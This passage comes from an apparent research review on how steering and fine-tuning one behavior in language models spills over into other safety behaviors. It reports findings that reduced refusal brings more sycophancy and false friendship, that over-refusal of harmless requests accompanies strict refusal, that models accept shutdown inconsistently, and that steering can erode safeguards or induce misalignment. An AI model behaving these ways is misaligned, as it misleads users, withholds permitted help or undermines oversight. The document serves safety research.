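Some effects went against the human pattern. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring toward users. Hunter and colleagues caution that example answers never show only one trait, so some of the spillover could come from the other traits in those answers, as can happen with an impure contrast set.

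Two traits can also appear more symmetrically related under one method than under another. The effect of trait A on trait B correlated with the reverse effect at 0.56 for reinforcement learning, but at only 0.18 for fine-tuning. Still, part of the pattern carries over between methods, since spillover from written instructions correlated at 0.58 with spillover from fine-tuning in the same models.

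### Differences between models

Researchers can also check whether models that show more of one behavior tend to show more of another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviors, including honesty, privacy protection and accepting shutdown. Many of the 904 scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user claims experience at a well-known startup program to get help polishing a business plan that loses $90 per customer. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5.

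Models that scored well on one behavior usually scored well on others. The correlations between behaviors averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. One general factor explained 60.2% of the variation, while the next explained 7.8%. Since each behavior had its own scenarios, a halo effect within a single answer can't explain these correlations.

This 60.2% is close to the 64% under steering, but it describes how 24 models differ from one another, while the 64% describes how one model changes when researchers steer it in about 50 directions. A strong correlation between honesty and privacy protection across models does not imply that steering one model toward honesty will make it protect privacy.

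Psychologists make the same distinction between differences across people and changes within one person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes how people who respond faster on tests are often more accurate too, yet the same person makes more mistakes when trying to go faster. Similarly, *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that fear and avoidance had only positive correlations across people but were negatively correlated within a few individuals.

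Developers are an obvious cause of correlations between behaviors across language models. A company that invests heavily in safety may train its models to be honest and, separately, to protect privacy. Those models will score well on both even if neither behavior affects the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across goals could produce their general factor. Capability may also contribute, since it correlated at 0.72 with the factor in the 19 models they had capability data for. Steering a single model does not change who trained it, so it removes one of the main reasons for the behaviors to vary together.

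Only self-preservation correlated negatively with the general factor, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a tension between self-preservation and alignment. But they scored models higher for accepting shutdown, so the negative correlation would mean that better-aligned models accepted it slightly less. With only 24 models, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

The structure also depends on which tests researchers include. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks in 134 models and found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a tradeoff that would not have shown up in tests with only harmful requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to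 how strictly a model refused.

Models also differ in how much they elaborate, but this doesn't dominate their differences. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found five factors in models' answers to a questionnaire: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Verbosity is therefore distinct from deference and guardedness, at least in how models describe themselves.

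## What each answer means for separate safety controls

A developer might want a model to refuse fewer harmless requests without flattering users more. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested how well steering can change one such behavior without changing others. The researchers steered three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to refuse less, to make up fewer facts or to show less bias against demographic groups. They used five methods of building and applying vectors, and measured the effects on 18 sets of test questions.

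### Side effects on other safety behaviors

Besides the steered behaviors, the tests cover honesty, moral and political judgments, reasoning and four social behaviors: sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, posing as a person and fostering a false friendship with the user. Siu and colleagues summarize the spillover in one number:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

Here y and y′ are the scores on a test before and after steering, and the sum runs over the n tests of behaviors that steering did not target. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so a 20-point change on one of four tests produces the same result, 10, as a 10-point change on all four. The table shows averages over the models and methods, in percentage points, excluding the political questions.

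| Measured behavior | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The formula counts good and bad changes alike, so the researchers also measured the two separately. Harmful changes accounted for 84% of the squared total, and for 99% of the effect of suppressing refusal on social behaviors. Models that refused less were consistently more sycophantic and more likely to foster false friendships. GPT-4o scored these behaviors, and Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends rather than precise measurements.

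The link between refusal and sycophancy has several possible explanations. Refusing a request and contradicting a user both withhold something the user wants, so the behaviors may overlap in meaning. Assistant training may have taught the two together. The link may also come from the tests, because a model that declines to answer can't flatter the user in that answer. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible explanation, but stress that their experiments don't test it.

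Some of the spillover depends on the method. Steering Llama to make up fewer facts also made it more faithful to texts in the prompt when the vector came from principal component analysis, but less faithful when the vector was a difference of means from multiple-choice questions. A fixed link between the two kinds of error would not change sign. The spillover also depends on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

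Reasoning scores changed by only about one point. The reasoning tests are multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter, so a change of tone can hardly affect the score. That can't fully explain the small change, because the moral questions had the same format and their scores changed much more. The researchers had also discarded steering settings that strongly altered the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions, and those settings were probably the most likely to damage reasoning. In one additional test, on long documents, scores could hardly have fallen because unsteered Llama answered only 26% of the questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing among four options.

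Conditional steering adds the vector only to prompts that resemble those it is meant for, as measured by the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a stored direction. Removing the filter on settings made ordinary steering more effective but often more than doubled its entanglement. For refusal, conditional steering kept this extra effectiveness with about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It did worse for bias, because questions about bias resembled ordinary instructions so closely that the method often added the vector to the wrong prompts. Conditionally steering Llama to stay faithful to its source texts still made it more biased, less moral and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

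Conditional steering, which applies a vector only on certain prompts, can't separate two behaviors in the response to a single prompt. If the vector makes the model flatter users whenever it is active, conditional steering only reduces how often that happens.

### The cost of leaving a behavior unchanged

Suppose overlap is the only problem, so that the later layers pass everything on unchanged. Let a be the direction along which the model reads behavior A, and s the direction for a safety behavior S. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is c. A developer who wants to raise A by one unit without changing S needs a push x with

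a · x = 1 and s · x = 0

Any part of x that is orthogonal to both a and s makes the push longer without changing either behavior. The shortest x therefore lies in the plane of a and s, where we can write

a = c s + √(1 − c²) e

with e a direction of length 1 that is orthogonal to s. Since x must be orthogonal to s, it is a multiple t of e. Then a · x = t√(1 − c²), and setting this to 1 gives

length of x = 1/√(1 − c²)

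If S did not matter, the shortest push would be a itself, with a length of 1. The more the two directions overlap, the longer the push must be to leave S unchanged: 1.05 times as long at c = 0.3, 1.15 times at 0.5 and 2.29 times at 0.9. Such a push exists unless the two directions coincide or are exactly opposite.

In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.9, the engineer had to raise the steering strength about fivefold. The two results agree because removing the overlap also shortens the vector to 0.44 of its original length, and 5.26 × 0.44 is about 2.3. A longer push also magnifies the effects the first-order account omits, making them about five times as large at c = 0.9 as they would be without protecting S.

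With several protected behaviors, c² becomes the share of a's squared length that lies in the space spanned by their directions. Suppose ten such directions are orthogonal to one another and each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a. The share is then 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, and the push is 3.16 times as long as it would be with no protected behaviors. With only one of the ten protected, it is about 1.05 times as long.

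Removing chance overlap lengthens the push much less. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the share is on average the number of protected directions divided by 4,096. Protecting the 66 other behaviors in the study by Ong and colleagues would lengthen the push by less than 1%. Protecting 4,000 directions would make it about 6.5 times as long, and protecting 4,096 independent directions would leave no push. If chance overlap were the only obstacle, developers could control any reasonable list of safety behaviors separately, but no vector could leave everything else in a crowded model unchanged.

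The same calculation covers links in the later layers if the developer knows J. The developer replaces r_S with Jᵀr_S, which is r_S traced back through those layers to the steering layer, and replaces r_A with Jᵀr_A. In the earlier example with J = [[1, 0], [0.4, 1]], these two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.37, so the formula gives a length of 1.08, the length of the compensating vector (1, −0.4). But J varies from prompt to prompt, so a push that leaves S unchanged on average may raise it on some prompts and lower it on others.

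### When the behaviors are related by meaning

When two behaviors constrain each other by definition, no design can make them independently controllable. For example, a model can't follow every instruction and also refuse harmful ones, so the developer has to choose how much of one behavior to give up for the other.

That choice can differ between prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) steers toward refusal with a push that depends on the current activation, which it multiplies by a matrix Δ. It chooses Δ so that

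ΔH_b = 0

where the columns of H_b are activations from harmless prompts. The push therefore vanishes on those prompts. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, though, 4,096 independent harmless activations are enough to force Δ to be zero everywhere, so with a large sample the protection can only be approximate. Better recognition of harmful requests can reduce the conflict between helpfulness and refusal, but a request that is useful to most people and dangerous in a few hands still forces a choice.

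### When the model learned the link from text

If the model learned a correlation from text, the developer has more options, including changing the text. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all of them in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

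Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. Fine-tuning doesn't force a model to adopt both habits, even when they occur together in every example, as they did here.

The method works only if the instruction describes the unwanted trait, so the developer has to know which trait to look for. It also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly. In other experiments, some prompts could still bring out traits that the method had suppressed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses an added set of weights for the same purpose, warns that a method can look successful only because it prevents learning. A fair test needs to check whether a wanted trait still carries over to new tasks when the unwanted one is suppressed.

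Developers can also select training examples that are less likely to cause side effects. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) scores in advance how strongly the examples that improve an ability also affect behaviors the developer wants to keep. In one case, with a score of 0.08, the ability could improve without harming those behaviors. At 0.77, most of the useful examples affected them too, so limiting the side effects also limited the improvement.

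These methods act on fine-tuning data, but many links between behaviors probably come from the much larger pretraining data. To remove such a link, a developer could train the model against the unwanted behavior, as Hahm and colleagues did, although links can run through a third behavior, which makes them hard to find. The developer could instead leave the link in place and steer against it. The model then has to act like a kind of person who is rare in its training data, such as someone very warm who refuses firmly, so its behavior in new situations may be harder to predict.

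### When storage is crowded or shared

If crowding causes the spillover, a wider model should reduce it, but Ong and colleagues found no decline in side effects in the wider of their two Gemma models. Training can also influence whether two tasks share the same machinery. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. The networks had to infer the right rule from four examples.

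The researchers trained some networks on an equal mix of both rules throughout. For the others, one rule made up 90% of the examples at the start, and the mix gradually became even. The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one task but keep doing the other. Networks trained on the even schedule often refused the wrong task as well, while those trained on the uneven schedule rarely did.

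To find out why, the researchers disabled the second attention layer in networks that had not yet had the refusal training. Under the even schedule, accuracy fell to 52% and 43% on the two tasks, so both depended on that layer. Under the uneven schedule, it fell to 2% on one task and stayed at 99% on the other. The rules were the same under both schedules, so the sharing was an artifact of representation that different training could avoid.

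These networks had 128 dimensions and only two tasks, so lack of space probably doesn't explain why they shared machinery. A wider network might also share it. Only 22 of 100 networks trained on the even schedule learned both rules well enough to include in the comparison. In the uneven schedule, one rule made up about 70% of the examples on average, so the order of the examples may not be the only cause of the difference. It is unknown whether a similar schedule could separate sycophancy from warmth in a large model.

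Better features are another possible remedy for crowding, but the sparse autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested still produced features that affected several concepts.

### When the vector is at fault

*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering can weaken a model's safeguards even when its purpose is harmless. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tried to remove the part of a steering vector that does this damage, using vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three open models. Subtracting the known refusal direction helped only a little.

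They then used optimization to find a direction whose removal would restore the model's refusal of harmful requests. The vector had to keep its intended effect, and the model could not refuse more harmless requests. Removing this direction brought safety back to about the unsteered level or higher. The vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect on average, depending on the model.

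Both constraints were necessary. In one test without them, the refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points, and the behavior the vector was meant to increase fell well below its unsteered level. A search that rewards only safety can therefore produce a model that refuses almost everything.

Most of the loss of safety in these experiments was avoidable, which suggests that steering methods cause much of the spillover. However, the search may have compensated for a link in the later layers instead of removing an impurity. Better distance measures have helped less so far, since COAST did little better than a simple rotation.

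| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related meanings | The link persists in every context and model | Choose a trade-off, if necessary for each kind of prompt | No design makes the controls fully independent |
| Correlation in text | The link follows the training data and weakens when a prompt contradicts it | Change the data, unlearn the link or steer against it | The developer must know the link, and unusual combinations may be unpredictable |
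| Crowded storage | Unrelated concepts affect each other, and the pairs differ between training runs | Wider models, better features, different training | Wider models have not yet shown fewer side effects |
| Faulty method | The spillover changes with the contrast set or steering method | Purer vectors, better distance measures, conditional use | A better vector doesn't remove links inside the model |

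These signs are only clues. For example, a model can learn a link from text so thoroughly that a contradicting prompt hardly weakens it.

### Whether safety traits should move together

Some researchers see links between good traits as an advantage. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, took a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary answers and 500 safety examples. The safety examples were all about harassment for some models and all about illegal acts for others. These models became safer in general, even in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. For example, the models trained on harassment examples also improved in the weapons category.

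Anthropic reports a similar benefit on its Alignment Science Blog. It trained a model on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people about ethical dilemmas. Harmful actions then fell to zero in tests where the model faced such dilemmas itself while working independently with tools. If the relevant traits had been fully separate, Anthropic would have had to train each one and anticipate every situation that called for it.

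Linked traits could also be easier to audit. Twenty on/off controls allow more than a million combinations, too many to test. If the twenty behaviors vary along only three dimensions, tests at a few points along each dimension may cover most of what the model can do. But this works only if the behaviors stay linked in situations the auditor can't test.

The main argument for independent controls is that a harmful change to one trait also harms every trait linked to it. Training on insecure code has this effect, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that steering can also produce misaligned behavior across unrelated kinds of task.

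Suppose each of three safety traits fails on 1% of difficult prompts. If the failures are independent, at least one trait fails on about 3% of these prompts, but all three fail together on only one in a million. If the traits always fail together, all three fail on 1% of the prompts and none fails on the rest. Linked traits are therefore better when any single failure is serious, but worse when the traits serve as backups for one another.

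The choice also depends on the developer's goal. During initial training, when every safety trait should improve, links between traits are useful because training against one problem can help with many others. They are unhelpful when a developer wants to correct one fault in a model that otherwise behaves well. Some links are unwelcome at any stage. For example, models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

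*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidelines for its model, weighs a related choice between clear rules and general judgment. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they often don't cover new situations. Anthropic relies mostly on judgment, with a few rules, and notes that training even narrow behavior often has broad effects. A developer could treat steering similarly, using separately tested controls for a few critical behaviors and letting the other traits change together.

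How well general judgment transfers may depend on the values it rests on. Del Pinal and colleagues trained their models on four ethical outlooks, which ranked differently for safety under broad training than under narrow training. They suggest that an outlook with little support in the pretraining text may work well on familiar cases but less well on new ones.

### What to test before using a vector

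A developer who doesn't know the cause of a link can still measure what a particular vector does, but this requires testing the steered model's answers at the intended strength and on the kinds of prompts users will send. Examining the vector's geometry is not enough. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between how well steering worked and the distance between activations with and without the behavior.

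The results of Siu and colleagues suggest testing social behaviors and moral judgments first, and not treating stable reasoning scores as evidence of safety. Forecasts of spillover can identify other behaviors to test. Tests of refusal should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, because a change in either can hide a problem with the other. If several vectors will be active together, the developer should also test them together, since their effects may not add up at full strength.

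Comparing the steered and unsteered answers to each prompt can reveal opposite changes that cancel out in an average. Detecting rare failures also takes many prompts. If a model fails with probability p on each prompt, the chance of seeing no failure in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The sycophancy test that Siu and colleagues used has 110 prompts, so a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of 2.7%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

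When a test reveals spillover, the developer can also use the earlier comparisons with random vectors, other contrast sets and contradicting prompts to look for a remedy. It may be enough to steer less strongly, build the vector from different examples, or add a standing instruction that describes the model as warm but frank.
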